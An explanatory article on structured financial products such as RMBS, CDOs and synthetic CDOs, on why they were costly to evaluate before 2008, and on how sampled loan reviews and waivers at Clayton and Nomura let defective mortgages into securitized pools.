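# Complex structured financial products and the limits of evaluating them

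## What structured products are and what it takes to evaluate one

A structured financial product is a security that pays its holder out of a pool of loans or other assets, under contract rules that set the order of payment. Banks make these products through securitization. They pool mortgages, car loans or corporate debts and move them into a separate legal entity, which sells securities and repays them from the cash the pool brings in. Because the entity is separate, repayment depends on the loans and not on the health of the bank that made them. The securities are divided into tranches. Senior tranches are paid first, and losses reach them only after the junior tranches, whose holders earn a higher return for taking more risk. In the years before 2008, investors around the world bought tranches of American home loans, believing the senior ones were almost free of risk. Many of those tranches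 later lost much of their value.

### From mortgages to tranches

*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2019) illustrates most of the mechanics with a pool of 100 mortgages, each of which should pay $1,000, for a total of $100,000. The senior tranche collects the first $85,000, the middle tranche the next $10,000, and the junior tranche the remaining $5,000. If the pool brings in x dollars, a tranche that runs from a to b receives min(x, b) − min(x, a).

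| Mortgages that pay nothing | Cash from the pool | Senior tranche | Middle tranche | Junior tranche |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $85,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 5 | $95,000 | $85,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 12 | $88,000 | $85,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| 20 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $0 | $0 |

Five failures wipe out the junior tranche and cause no losses in the others. Twelve cost the middle tranche 70% of its money. The senior tranche starts losing money at the sixteenth failure, and even 20 failures cost it less than 6%. Practitioners usually describe a tranche by the losses on the pool rather than by the cash it collects. A tranche's attachment point is the level of pool losses at which it starts to lose money, here 5% for the middle tranche and 15% for the senior one.

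The rules for dividing the cash are called the waterfall. In the example, the waterfall is a single line of arithmetic. A real one also divides interest and pays fees, and it commonly diverts cash from junior to senior holders if the pool deteriorates.

When the pool consists of home loans, the tranches are called residential mortgage-backed securities, or RMBS. The senior tranche appeals to cautious buyers because it can be much safer than the loans behind it. Suppose each mortgage has a 10% chance of paying nothing. If the failures are independent, more than 15 of the 100 mortgages fail only about 4% of the time, and the senior tranche then usually loses a small part of its value. If the mortgages either all fail or all pay, the senior tranche has a 10% chance of losing everything. Each loan is equally risky in both cases, but the default correlation, the degree to which the loans fail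 together, is different.

An evaluator has to examine the loans behind an RMBS if it is "private-label", meaning that it lacks the implicit guarantee of the US government. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) describes how agencies such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought mortgages that met their size and quality standards and resold them with that guarantee. Loans outside those standards, including subprime loans to people with weak credit records, reached investors as private-label securities.

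### From tranches to CDOs, and from CDOs to CDO-squareds

Bankers struggled to sell the lower tranches of mortgage pools, including those rated BBB. The rating agencies, chiefly Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, grade debt on a scale that starts at AAA, and the BBB grades are the lowest that count as "investment grade". *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the final report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US Congress, quotes a Credit Suisse banker who told a conference, "So we created the investor." That investor was the collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, a securitization whose pool holds bonds, loans or tranches of other securitizations.

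A CDO based on the example would buy the middle tranches of ten separate pools of 100 mortgages. These ten $10,000 tranches form a new pool of $100,000, which is divided into three tranches in the same way. If 12 mortgages fail in one of the original pools and no more than five fail in any other, the CDO collects $93,000. Its senior tranche gets its full $85,000, its middle tranche gets $8,000 and its junior tranche gets nothing. But if 12 mortgages fail in every original pool, each pool's middle tranche pays $3,000 and the CDO collects $30,000. The CDO's senior holders then lose almost two thirds of their money, even though the senior holders of all ten original pools are paid in full.

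Pooling the middle tranches of ten such CDOs repeats the step and creates a CDO-squared. (Putting tranches into a new pool, at any level, is called re-securitization.) The payment to one investor now depends on 10,000 mortgages and 111 waterfalls: 100 for the mortgage pools, ten for the CDOs and one for the CDO-squared. Errors in judging the mortgages also grow from each level to the next.

The example is simpler than the real products, but its proportions are not much smaller. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, a study at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that the average CDO of asset-backed securities held 137 assets and issued seven tranches. The numbers are similar for CDO-squareds on corporate debt, which have one layer fewer. These usually contain eight to ten inner tranches, each on 80 to 120 companies, according to *CDO Squareds* in the trade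 publication GlobalCapital. CDOs routinely held tranches of other CDOs. Of the 727 CDOs in Cordell and colleagues' data, 628 held at least some, but only 48 had at least half of their pool in other CDOs, which is the study's threshold for calling a deal a CDO-squared.

### Credit default swaps and synthetic CDOs

The supply of BBB mortgage tranches for CDOs to buy was limited, but credit default swaps removed this limit. In a credit default swap, the protection buyer pays a regular fee to the protection seller, who pays out if a named asset defaults. This resembles insurance, except that the protection buyer need not own the asset. A bank may use a swap to shed the risk of a loan it has made, and a speculator may use one to bet that a security will fail. Both take the risk that the protection seller will be unable to pay if the asset defaults.

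A synthetic CDO takes on risk by selling such swaps. In the earlier example, the CDO could sell ten swaps, each covering one of the $10,000 middle tranches, instead of owning the tranches. Its investors put in $100,000, which it keeps in safe securities, and it pays them from the interest and the swap fees. If 12 mortgages fail in one of the pools, that pool's middle tranche loses $7,000, and the CDO pays that amount to the protection buyer. That leaves $93,000 for the CDO's investors, the same as if it had owned the tranches.

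In practice, the most senior investors often put in no cash. They sold protection to the CDO through another swap and owed money only if losses reached their slice, which commonly made up 70% to 80% of the structure. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's preliminary staff report *Credit Derivatives and Mortgage-Related Credit Derivatives* (2010) describes an early corporate deal of this type, from JP Morgan's BISTRO programme of 1997. Its attachment points were as simple as those in the example. The bank that had made the loans bore the first 1.5% of losses, investors bore losses from 1.5% to 7%, and a "super-senior" counterparty bore the rest.

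According to the same staff report, a manager without swaps needed about nine months to collect $300 million to $400 million of mortgage tranches for a CDO. Swaps cut this to three to five weeks, and deals grew to between $1 billion and $2 billion. Swaps also let several CDOs take on the risk of the same bond. Cordell and colleagues calculate that $64 billion of BBB-rated subprime bonds turned into $140 billion of CDO collateral.

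A CDO that owns its bonds bought them from sellers who wanted to get rid of them but may have had ordinary reasons for doing so. In a synthetic CDO, every asset is a credit default swap, and the counterparty to each swap gets paid if the underlying bond defaults. Some of these counterparties were hedging, and others thought the housing market was about to fall.

### Growth and collapse

The Commission's staff used data from Citigroup and Moody's to estimate yearly issuance of CDOs on asset-backed securities, the type that came to hold mostly mortgage tranches. Issuance was $22 billion in 2003. It more than doubled the next year, to $58 billion, reached $106 billion the year after, and peaked in 2006 at $217 billion, about ten times the 2003 figure. In 2007 it dropped to $162 billion, and in 2008 there was almost none. Synthetic deals and hybrids (part swaps, part bonds) made up 17% of the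 total in 2004 and 61% in 2007.

Cordell and colleagues, who classified the deals one by one, put the total at $641 billion for 1999 to 2007. They expected $420 billion of that, or 65%, to be written off. The write-off figure is partly an estimate, but 71% of the write-downs had already happened by March 2011. Totals for CDOs vary a good deal between sources because the definitions vary. Zuckerman, who counts CDOs in general, gives a figure of over $500 billion for 2006. By his account, issuance was back above $100 billion in 2014.

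### Who takes part, and what each has to know

Securities firms such as Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs underwrote CDOs. They approved the assets, structured the tranches and sold them, typically for a fee of 0.5% to 1.25% of the deal. An underwriter has to know what the rating agencies will accept and what buyers will pay. While it collects the assets, it also has to know what they are worth, because it bears the loss if their price falls. It has much less need to know how the deal will perform five years later. Michael Lamont, who had co-headed the CDO business at Deutsche Bank, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that judging the assumptions in the agencies' models was not his job.

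Most CDOs also had a manager, an investment firm that picked the assets for a yearly fee based on the size of the pool. The manager should know the assets best.

A tranche is harder for the rating agencies to rate than a company's bond. A rating is an estimate of either the chance of default or the expected loss, depending on the agency. An analyst can estimate either one for a single company without considering other companies, but for a tranche, as Coval and colleagues stress, the analyst needs to know how all the assets in the pool behave together.

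Hedge funds often bought the junior tranches, and by the mid-2000s other CDOs were the main buyers of the middle ones. Senior tranches went to institutions that wanted a AAA rating or were required by their own rules to have one, though underwriters kept some. Insurers such as AIG took on the risk of senior tranches by selling credit default swaps on them instead of buying them. Whoever ends up holding a tranche needs to answer the questions that the other parties could pass along: what is in the pool, how the waterfall treats the tranche, how likely losses are to reach it, and what the seller knows about the assets that the buyer does not.

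Supervisors had the least information of any group. Underwriters generally sold CDOs under Rule 144A, which exempts sales to large institutions from public registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Bank supervisors need to know who holds the risk and how much of it remains in the banks, but even the size of the market for credit derivatives (credit default swaps and similar contracts) was uncertain. The contracts were private, so outsiders had to rely on surveys. For 2006, the British Bankers Association reported over $20 trillion of them, and the dealers' own trade body reported over $34 trillion. In its final report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that supervisors recognized early on that CDOs and swaps could concentrate risk instead of spreading it, but reacted weakly.

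### When the seller knows more

The standard economic account of what happens when one side of a trade knows more than the other goes back to Akerlof's (1970) paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2011) gives a simplified version. A working used car is worth $1,000, but one car in five is a lemon, worth nothing, and only the seller can tell. A buyer who picks at random can expect $800 of value and will offer no more than that. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain on the market. Buyers work this out, and trade stops. It resumes only if a working car is worth at least $200 more to buyers than to owners.

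Akerlof's model shows that the market can collapse completely even when every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. In the model, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At any price p up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2. A buyer values that car at only three quarters of p, so no cars sell at any price.

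Markets find remedies for asymmetric information, several of which Akerlof discussed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the award of the economics prize he shared, gives the example of a dealer's guarantee. Credit scores and ratings serve a similar purpose in lending. According to one theory, tranching is also a remedy, because the holder of a senior tranche hardly needs to know how good the pool is.

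If 20 percent of used cars are lemons, a buyer who picks a hundred at random will get about 20 and can lower his offer to account for them. He can't do this if the seller picked the cars, because the seller may have included more lemons. Similarly, a buyer of a mortgage pool can infer little about it from the share of bad loans in the market until he knows how the loans were chosen.

Nor was superior knowledge on the seller's side the whole story. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the greatest losses on CDOs fell on big arrangers such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS and on guarantors such as AIG, which had trusted their own models and kept or insured the tranches that looked safest. An evaluator therefore has to guard against a seller who knows better, and also against one who is sincerely wrong. The work falls into six steps:

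1. Read the documents. Establish what the pool holds, down to the individual loans, and what the waterfall does with each dollar.
2. Check the loans. Compare a sample of loan files with the guidelines that the lender was supposed to follow.
3. Estimate the losses. Work out how likely they are to pass the tranche's attachment point, which requires a view on default correlation as well as on each loan.
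4. Ask who chose the assets, and whether that person gains if they fail.
5. Test for tampering. A seller with many pools to fill can concentrate the bad assets in a few of them, and no single pool need look odd.
6. Decide how far to rely on others (raters, model builders, supervisors) for whatever one cannot check oneself.

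## Reading the documents and tracing the assets

A buyer of an RMBS tranche starts with the prospectus, which in the United States usually consists of a general part and a supplement with the terms of the particular deal. *Disclosure's Failure in the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Schwarcz, 2008) reports that each is close to 200 pages long. The prospectus summarizes the pool, lists the risks and sets out the waterfall. Details of the individual mortgages are in a separate data file.

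The waterfall needs the closest reading because it has many conditions. For instance, if the value of the pool falls below a set ratio to the senior debt, cash goes to senior holders instead of junior ones. Other clauses let senior holders force a sale of the assets after a default. Two tranches with the same attachment point can therefore pay quite differently in a bad year.

A CDO buyer has to do all this for the CDO and then again for every security in its pool. Even finding out what the pool held took some work. From 2005, European rules required most CDOs to publish a prospectus, usually on the Irish Stock Exchange's website, but not an itemized list of assets. *Inefficiencies in the Information Thicket* (Bartlett, 2010) explains that an investor who wanted the list had to look up the deal's trustee, the bank that administers it, and get the monthly report from the trustee's site.

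Buyers of a CDO often had to decide before a complete list of its assets existed. The manager could take up to six months after the sale to finish buying the assets, and could go on trading them after that. Some investors who bought CDOs in 2005 ended up exposed to mortgages from 2006 and 2007, when lending was worse. *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem* (Hardie and MacKenzie, 2014), a study based on 104 interviews with people in these markets, also describes pairs of managers who each bought a tranche of the other's CDO. The value of each CDO then depended on the other, so an investor tracing the assets would never reach the end.

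### Haldane's billion pages

Haldane (2009) used typical figures from deal documents and Bloomberg data to estimate how much a diligent investor would have to read. He presented the estimate in *Rethinking the financial network*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability.

| Item | Figure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in a CDO-squared prospectus | 300 | |
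| Pages in a CDO prospectus | 300 | |
| Pages in an RMBS prospectus | 200 | |
| CDO tranches in a CDO-squared | 125 | |
| RMBS in a CDO | 150 | |
| Mortgages in an RMBS | 5,000 | |
| Pages to read for a CDO | 30,300 | 300 + 200 × 150 |
| Pages to read for a CDO-squared | 1,125,000,300 | 300 + 200 × 150 × 300 × 125 |
| Mortgages behind a CDO, at most | 750,000 | 150 × 5,000 |
| Mortgages behind a CDO-squared, at most | 93,750,000 | 125 × 150 × 5,000 |

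The published figure of a billion pages for the CDO-squared is about 300 times too high. The calculation multiplies the 200 pages of an RMBS prospectus by the 300 pages of a CDO prospectus, as if the investor had to reread all 150 RMBS prospectuses for every page of the CDO's own. The method Haldane used for the CDO gives the correct total. Each of the 125 CDOs requires reading 30,300 pages, and the CDO-squared's own prospectus adds 300, which makes 3,787,800 pages.

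At a page a minute, reading an RMBS prospectus takes a little over three hours. Reading the documents for a CDO takes about three months of full-time work, and reading the nearly four million pages for a CDO-squared takes almost 32 years.

### What survives the corrections

Even the smaller figure counts a document again every time it appears, and there must have been many repeats. The 93.75 million mortgages in the last row are more than twice as many as existed in the United States, judging by Hardie and MacKenzie's estimate that 19.6 million was nearly half the total. Bartlett's figures indicate the overlap in real deals. The bond insurers Ambac and MBIA had guaranteed 59 CDOs, which ultimately depended on about 541 other CDOs and over 5,000 mortgage-backed securities. If those 541 CDOs had each held 150 RMBS, with no repeats, they alone would have held about 81,000. If Bartlett's 5,000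 covers every layer, as his wording suggests, someone reading each document once would have had to read about 1.2 million pages to cover both insurers' entire CDO business, which was about $60 billion of guarantees.

The page count assumed for an RMBS prospectus may be too low, however. Schwarcz reports that the prospectus has two parts of nearly 200 pages each. If so, the investor has almost twice as much to read at the bottom layer, though deals from the same issuer often share the general part.

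Nobody has to read every prospectus, because they resemble each other. An analyst who has read 20 of the 150 in a CDO will know roughly what the rest contain. But a sample won't reveal whether ten inner CDOs all hold the same bonds. To find that out, the buyer needs the full list of holdings at every layer. Such overlap means less to read, but it also makes the product riskier, because one bad bond then hurts several inner CDOs at once.

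The market had data files that made that feasible. Banks that arranged deals usually coded the waterfall as a file for Intex, a commercial program. A buyer could enter assumptions about defaults and interest rates and see what each tranche would receive. This worked well for an RMBS. One of Hardie and MacKenzie's interviewees ran a scenario in about 30 seconds and said that his bank's own servers would take less than ten. A rough price needed about 100,000 scenarios, which would take under 12 days at ten seconds each, or less if the bank split the work across several machines.

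Modeling a single scenario for a CDO down to the individual loans took hours, and analysts left it running overnight. Even at one hour per scenario, 100,000 scenarios would keep one machine busy for 11 years, so analysts settled for a handful. Someone also had to choose a sensible default rate for each RMBS in the pool, which was slow and skilled work. When US regulators told Citigroup in late 2007 to calculate capital for its AAA-rated CDO tranches, the bank needed several months to analyze the mortgages.

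More data does not necessarily help with choosing those default rates. *Information Failure* (2017) argues that hundreds of data fields on each loan are useless to an investor who doesn't know how the fields relate to one another. The problem is worse for new kinds of mortgage, which have no track record from which to learn those relationships.

Each re-securitization multiplies the number of assets to trace by roughly 50 to 150. Software replaces reading with computation, but it doesn't eliminate the work. The billion-page figure should still be dropped, along with the idea that a buyer must read every page.

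### A thin yield cannot pay for the analysis

Hardie and MacKenzie base an economic argument on this growth. The underlying mortgages pay a fixed amount of interest. Re-securitization can raise the yield on a AAA tranche, but it raises the number of loans behind the tranche far more, until the yield no longer covers the cost of understanding them. For three real deals, they looked up the margin (the yield above the buyer's own cost of borrowing) on the highest-yielding AAA tranche.

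The table below compares those margins on a $10 million holding with the cost of reading the documents. The page counts are Haldane's, with the CDO-squared count corrected. The reading costs are based on a hypothetical analyst who costs $100 an hour, including overheads, and reads a page a minute.

| | RMBS | CDO | CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.24% | 0.40% | 1.30% |
| Margin per year on $10 million | $24,000 | $40,000 | $130,000 |
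| Analyst hours this would buy | 240 | 400 | 1,300 |
| Pages to read | 200 | 30,300 | 3,787,800 |
| Cost of reading them | $333 | $50,500 | $6.3 million |
| Mortgages behind the product | 4,507 | 352,000 | 19.6 million |
| Yearly margin per mortgage | $5.33 | 11 cents | 0.7 cents |

The RMBS buyer can pay for the reading with five days' margin, while the CDO buyer needs 15 months' worth and the CDO-squared buyer nearly 49 years' worth. The CDO-squared buyer would still need years of margin without Haldane's inputs. Timberwolf I, the CDO-squared that Hardie and MacKenzie examined, held only 56 CDOs. If each of these held 88 securities, the maximum in their example of a CDO, the buyer would face about a million pages and a bill of $1.7 million, or 13 years' margin.

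The buyer can spend only part of the margin on analysis, because the margin also has to cover expected losses and the cost of capital. Software is another expense. One bank paid $1.5 million a year for Intex, which equals the entire margin on $625 million of the RMBS tranche.

Buying without reading still wasn't necessarily rational, because the buyer was risking $10 million, not just the margin. Spending $50,500 to understand a CDO is worthwhile if it offers more than about a 1-in-200 chance of avoiding a total loss. If a product pays $40,000 a year and costs $50,500 to understand, the obvious response is not to buy it. Buying it unread makes sense only for someone with good reason to think that somebody else has analyzed it, and most buyers of senior tranches took the rating as that reason.

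Before CDOs took over the market, specialist investors bought the lower tranches of mortgage pools. They earned enough to pay for careful analysis and insisted on having time to go through the loans' electronic records. Buyers of the senior tranches could rely on this scrutiny without paying for it. CDO managers then outbid the specialists, accepting lower yields and less time for analysis. The time to decide on a purchase fell from a week to a day or less, and all the tranches of a new RMBS often sold within four hours. One manager told Hardie and MacKenzie that his firm could do its analysis in an hour or two.

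Investors who bet against mortgages had neither problem, because they expected gains large enough to pay for a lot of research and their opportunity would last longer than an afternoon. Even they mostly bet against RMBS, although betting against CDOs would have paid more. Hardie and MacKenzie suggest that CDOs may have been too hard for them to evaluate as well.

The cost argument is much weaker for the largest holders, who could spread the expense over billions of dollars. At the same wage and reading speed, reading the 1.2 million pages behind Ambac's and MBIA's guarantees would have cost the two firms about $2 million in total, which is trivial next to $60 billion of risk. Thin margins therefore can't explain why the insurers failed to see what they had guaranteed, though they may explain why a small bank did not read the documents.

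### Whether investors used what they had

Schwarcz, a law professor, argues that the documents disclosed most, if not all, of the risks that brought down subprime securities, but that investors failed to understand them. Managers are likely to hire too few experts because the cost is definite and the benefit is vague. The employee who buys the security also has different interests from the institution. A fund manager who makes the same bad investment as others is seldom blamed for it, and checking hundreds of pages is a lot of work when the security already has a good rating.

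His premise about disclosure is open to dispute. When he wrote, shareholders of subprime lenders were already alleging in court that the companies had hidden how bad their loans were. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that prospectuses left out how few of the loans anyone had reviewed, so even a careful reader could not have learned this from them.

Bartlett looked for evidence in share prices. Ambac was a good test case because, unlike AIG, it had to publish the names and sizes of its largest guarantees every quarter. Anyone could then look up the prospectus and the trustee's reports for nearly every CDO it had insured. He used 100 trading days to estimate how Ambac's shares normally moved with the market, then measured how far they departed from that pattern when a rating agency downgraded something Ambac had guaranteed.

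He began with an ordinary bond. In January 2001 Standard & Poor's cut the rating of Pacific Gas & Electric, a Californian utility close to bankruptcy, by five steps. Ambac's shares fell 6% that day while the market rose 1.1%. MBIA's fell only 3.25%, though it had announced two weeks earlier that it had guaranteed $590 million of the utility's debt, against Ambac's $73 million. When the agencies cut the rating to junk two weeks later, MBIA's shares lost 8% relative to the market over two days, while Ambac's lost a statistically insignificant 2%. Investors did use the disclosure, but they took almost four weeks to do so, even with a simple bond and heavy press coverage.

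Ambac had guaranteed over $8 billion on six CDOs that each fell from AAA to below investment grade in a single day in 2008. Two of those days coincided with other bad news about the company. On the other four, Bartlett found no significant fall in Ambac's share price, and no reaction from short sellers or in the price of insuring Ambac's debt. The shares moved when Ambac reported the damage in its quarterly results.

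Four events are a small sample, and the shares were so volatile by then that a 13% drop on one of the days was not statistically significant. Investors may also have seen the downgrades coming. To check this possibility, Bartlett examined the work of the hedge fund Pershing Square, which had bet heavily against both insurers and so had a strong reason to look closely. In January 2008 the fund produced a model of the insurers' CDO guarantees. It made little use of the prospectuses and trustee reports, and its assumptions about the waterfalls were often wrong, but its loss estimates were remarkably close to the insurers' eventual losses.

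Bartlett concludes that the main obstacles were that nothing drew investors' attention to individual CDOs, and that those who did look had to gather scattered documents and enter the data by hand. The analysis itself was a smaller obstacle. This is more optimistic than Hardie and MacKenzie's account, but the two are compatible. Pershing Square stood to make enough from its bet to pay for months of work. It also needed only a rough estimate for a whole portfolio, where errors about single waterfalls matter less than they would to the buyer of one tranche.

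## Checking the loans by sample, and the defects that were waived

A prospectus and its data file describe the loans as the lender reported them. To find out whether the lender reported them correctly, someone has to open the loan files, which contain the borrower's application, the credit report, the appraisal of the house and the legal forms. Before 2008 this was mostly the job of the bank that bought the loans to securitize them, and the bank usually hired a specialist firm to do it. Clayton Holdings of Connecticut was the largest of these firms. One of its senior vice presidents, Beal (2010), in *Testimony of Vicki Beal*, described the procedure to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission:

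1. The client, often an investment bank about to buy a pool of loans, chooses a sample. It may draw the loans at random or pick the ones that worry it, such as loans to people with low credit scores. It generally doesn't tell Clayton which method it used.
2. The client sends Clayton the "loan tape", a spreadsheet of the lender's data on each loan, with instructions on what to check and by when.
3. Contract underwriters go through each file. They compare it with the tape, recalculate the borrower's income if the file documents it, and check that the loan was legal. They then grade the loan against the lender's underwriting guidelines (its rules on who may borrow how much) and any stricter limits that the client has added.
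4. The seller sees the list of failures and tries to cure them, by sending a missing document or explaining why the loan deserves a better grade. Clayton changes the grade if it agrees.
5. The client decides what to do about the loans that still fail. It can reject them, or it can waive the problem and buy them anyway. It settles this with the seller in a final call, along with the price. Clayton usually isn't on the call and generally doesn't learn which loans the client bought.

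Clayton charged a flat fee per loan, so it earned the same whatever grade it gave. But the client chose the sample, set the scope, owned the report and made the final decision. The underwriters assumed the documents in the file were genuine. They could notice that a borrower's stated income was implausible for his job, but they did not call his employer.

### What Clayton found

At a hearing in September 2010, Beal and Keith Johnson, Clayton's former president, explained the firm's totals for January 2006 to June 2007. Clayton reviewed about 911,000 loans in those 18 months. The transcript of the hearing is in Mehta's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*.

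| Grade | Meaning | Share of loans |
|---|---|---|
| EV-1 | Meets the guidelines | 54% |
| EV-2 | Breaks a guideline but has compensating factors, such as large savings | 18% |
| EV-3 | Breaks a guideline without enough compensating factors | 17% |
| EV-2W or EV-2T | Was an EV-3 until the client waived the problem (W) or gave the seller 30 days after the sale to fix it (T) | 11% |

Originally, then, 28% of the loans failed, or about 255,000. Clients let 39% of these back in, or about 100,000.

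Accounts of the sample size differ. Beal's written testimony says samples were 10% to 20% of the pool. At the hearing, the Commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, suggested 5% to 10%, and she answered that they were about 10%. The Huffington Post reported that samples fell as low as 5% at the height of the boom. Johnson remembered samples of 50% to 100% in the 1980s, when he worked for a bank that kept the loans it bought. Another witness blamed the decline on lenders, saying they told banks to look at fewer loans if they wanted to buy any.

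Clayton's Beal testified that an EV-3 loan is not necessarily bad, nor an EV-1 loan necessarily good. A loan could be graded EV-3 because its appraisal was unsupported, or because the borrower's credit score was 640 where the guidelines required 650. Clients also applied different standards. Deutsche Bank set strict limits and often told Clayton not to use the EV-2 grade, so borderline loans came back as EV-3s. That accounts for at least part of its waiver rate of about 50%. HousingWire nevertheless described the 46% of loans graded below EV-1 as "bad loans", including the 18% that had compensating factors.

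After the hearing, Clayton wrote to the Commission that its data were not standardized enough to compare one client with another. The Huffington Post, which obtained the letter, noted that Clayton had been trying to sell the service that produced the data. Still, the objection is reasonable, and it applies to the passing grades too. Lenders were loosening their guidelines throughout the period, so the 54% of loans that met them could include loans graded EV-1 in 2006 that would have failed a few years earlier.

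### How little a sample removes

Suppose a bank is buying 4,000 loans, of which 28% fail the guidelines, and Clayton checks 400 of them at random. On average, 112 of the 400 will fail. At Clayton's average waiver rate, the bank waives 44 of these and removes the other 68. It then securitizes the remaining 3,932 loans. These include the 44 waived loans and 1,008 defective loans among the 3,600 that Clayton did not check, so about 27% of the pool is defective. If the bank had waived nothing, it would have removed all 112 failures, and about 26% of the pool would still be defective.

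In general, if the reviewer samples a share *s* of the loans, a share *f* of all loans fails, and the client waives a share *w* of the failures found, the defective share of the pool sold is

*f* (1 − *s*(1 − *w*)) / (1 − *f s*(1 − *w*)).

| Share of the pool sampled | Defective after 39% waived | Defective with no waivers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 26% |
| 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 50% | 21% | 16% |
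| 100% | 13% | 0% |

The waivers attracted a lot of the anger. *They Really Did Know the Loans Were Bad…*, a post on the credit and bankruptcy blog Credit Slips, took them as proof that the banks knew what they were selling, and they may well be evidence of that. But with a 10% sample, waivers add less than one percentage point to the defects in the pool. They matter much more when the reviewer checks most of the files.

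A small random sample is useful instead for estimating the quality of the pool. With 112 failures out of 400, the bank can be 95% confident that between about 24% and 32% of the pool is defective. It therefore knows that roughly 1,000 of the 3,600 unopened files contain defective loans, but not which ones. It can open more files, pay less for the pool or decline to buy it.

According to both Beal and Johnson, banks used the reviews to negotiate the price of the loans. This makes sense for a bank that keeps the loans, because the discount compensates it for the defects. But it doesn't help the investors who buy the tranches unless the bank passes on the discount or at least discloses the findings. Johnson had read through many prospectuses and was not aware of any that included Clayton's results. US rules now require issuers to disclose such results. Johnson denied, however, that banks sought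 out flawed loans to profit from the discount. In his experience, sellers had more bargaining power until about 2005, because a bank that refused a loan knew that another bank would take it.

Johnson also offered Clayton's system for tracking failures to the three main rating agencies in 2006 and 2007. He said they all liked it, but none adopted it because issuers would have taken their business to a less demanding agency. In its letter, Clayton disputed parts of his account and insisted that it had never given the agencies any client's data.

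Rejecting a loan didn't necessarily keep it out of the market either, since the seller could put it into another pool. Johnson had heard people speak of a "three strikes" rule, under which a seller gave up on a loan only after three rejections. Adam Levitin, commenting on the Credit Slips post, pointed out that this would rarely happen. If each pool's buyer samples 10% of the loans, the chance that a defective loan is sampled three times in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If buyers also waive 39% of the failures they find, the chance of three rejections falls to about one in 4,400.

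### When the sample isn't random

At the hearing, Angelides extrapolated from Clayton's samples to the full loan pools and estimated that about 2.3 million loans would fail Clayton's review. He then cut the estimate to about a million to allow for failing loans that clients rejected. The cut was a mistake, because clients could reject only loans that Clayton had reviewed. If the samples were random, about 2.3 million failing loans remained among the unreviewed loans alone.

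But many of the samples may not have been random, and Clayton usually didn't know whether they were. Suppose that the 400 loans in the example were the riskiest-looking ones in the pool, which practitioners call an adverse sample, and that the other 3,600 fail half as often, at 14%. The review still finds 112 failures, and the bank still removes 68 of them. The pool sold now has 548 defective loans out of 3,932, which is 14% rather than 27%. The adverse sample filters out more defects than a random sample of the same size, 11% of the pool's total instead of 6%, but it can't be used to estimate the defect rate in the rest of the pool. The bank sees 112 failures in both cases and can't tell from them whether it is buying a pool with 14% defects or one with 27%. The figure of 2.3 million is therefore unreliable, and probably too high if adverse samples were common.

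An adverse sample is also limited by the accuracy of the information used to choose it. If the bank picks the loans that look riskiest on the tape, it will find borrowers who reported a low income but is less likely to find those whose income the lender overstated, because their loans look safe.

### Nomura's reviews in court

A lawsuit later exposed one bank's reviews in detail. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, sued the banks that had sold them private-label RMBS. Of 16 cases before the same judge, 15 settled, for a total of more than $20 billion. The last, against the Japanese bank Nomura and RBS, went to trial over seven senior tranches that had cost about $2 billion. According to the prospectuses, the lenders had generally followed their underwriting guidelines. In *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura Holding America, Inc*,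 Judge Cote (2015) found that this was false.

Nomura typically sampled 20% to 35% of a large pool, more than most of Clayton's clients did. Its traders set the sample size and had agreed with some lenders to cap it. They also insisted on choosing at least 90% of the sample with a Standard & Poor's program that used only the loan tape. The head of the review team complained that this made it impossible to target loans with misstated data. Because the sample was neither random nor properly targeted at the riskiest loans, it was a poor way to screen out bad loans and couldn't be used to estimate the quality of the whole pool.

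Clayton graded 38% of the Nomura loans it reviewed in 2006 and early 2007 as EV-3, and Nomura waived 58% of those. So 22% of the loans Clayton reviewed for Nomura failed but were accepted anyway, twice Clayton's average. Nomura argued, as Clayton had to the Commission, that its own extra limits had caused many of the failing grades. Cote rejected this because Clayton had repeatedly asked Nomura for extra credit limits and Nomura had never supplied any. Nomura's basic conditions for buying a loan were close to the loosest guidelines in the industry.

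Beal had told the Commission that clients looked at the failing loans individually before waiving them. Cote found that Nomura's three-person team waived far too many for that to be true. RBS, which underwrote four of the seven deals, was no more careful. On one deal, an RBS employee waived 30 of 33 failing loans in just over an hour. On another, he asked for a 25% sample because he thought the loans were "crap", but RBS sampled 6% and waived all 50 loans that failed.

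Nomura rejected many loans, including 29% in one pool and 41% in another. A buyer who sees results like these should worry about the loans it hasn't checked. Yet Nomura produced no evidence that it had ever enlarged a sample or abandoned a purchase because of such results. It didn't even record them in its loan database. When a review suggested that an appraisal was too high, the prospectus still used the lender's original figure.

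The court's evidence came from a much smaller sample. The agency's statistician sorted the loans behind each tranche into four bands by credit score and drew 25 at random from each band. A random sample of 100 has a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, even for a group of several thousand loans. An expert then regraded the 723 loans whose files were complete enough. *Nomura Found Liable in RMBS Trial*, a summary by Orrick, a law firm that represented RBS on appeal, reports that 45% to 59% of the sampled loans had material defects.

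Nomura's reviewers had checked 6,162 of the loans behind the seven tranches, more than eight times as many as the expert, and only about 9% of these carried a waiver or a failing grade. Some of the gap may be because the expert, who was working for the plaintiff, was stricter. But Nomura's passing grades were also unreliable. In 2006 Nomura hired an auditor to recheck some of its reviews. Of 109 loans that had passed, the auditor found that seven should have failed and another 29 lacked essential documents, but Nomura changed nothing in response.

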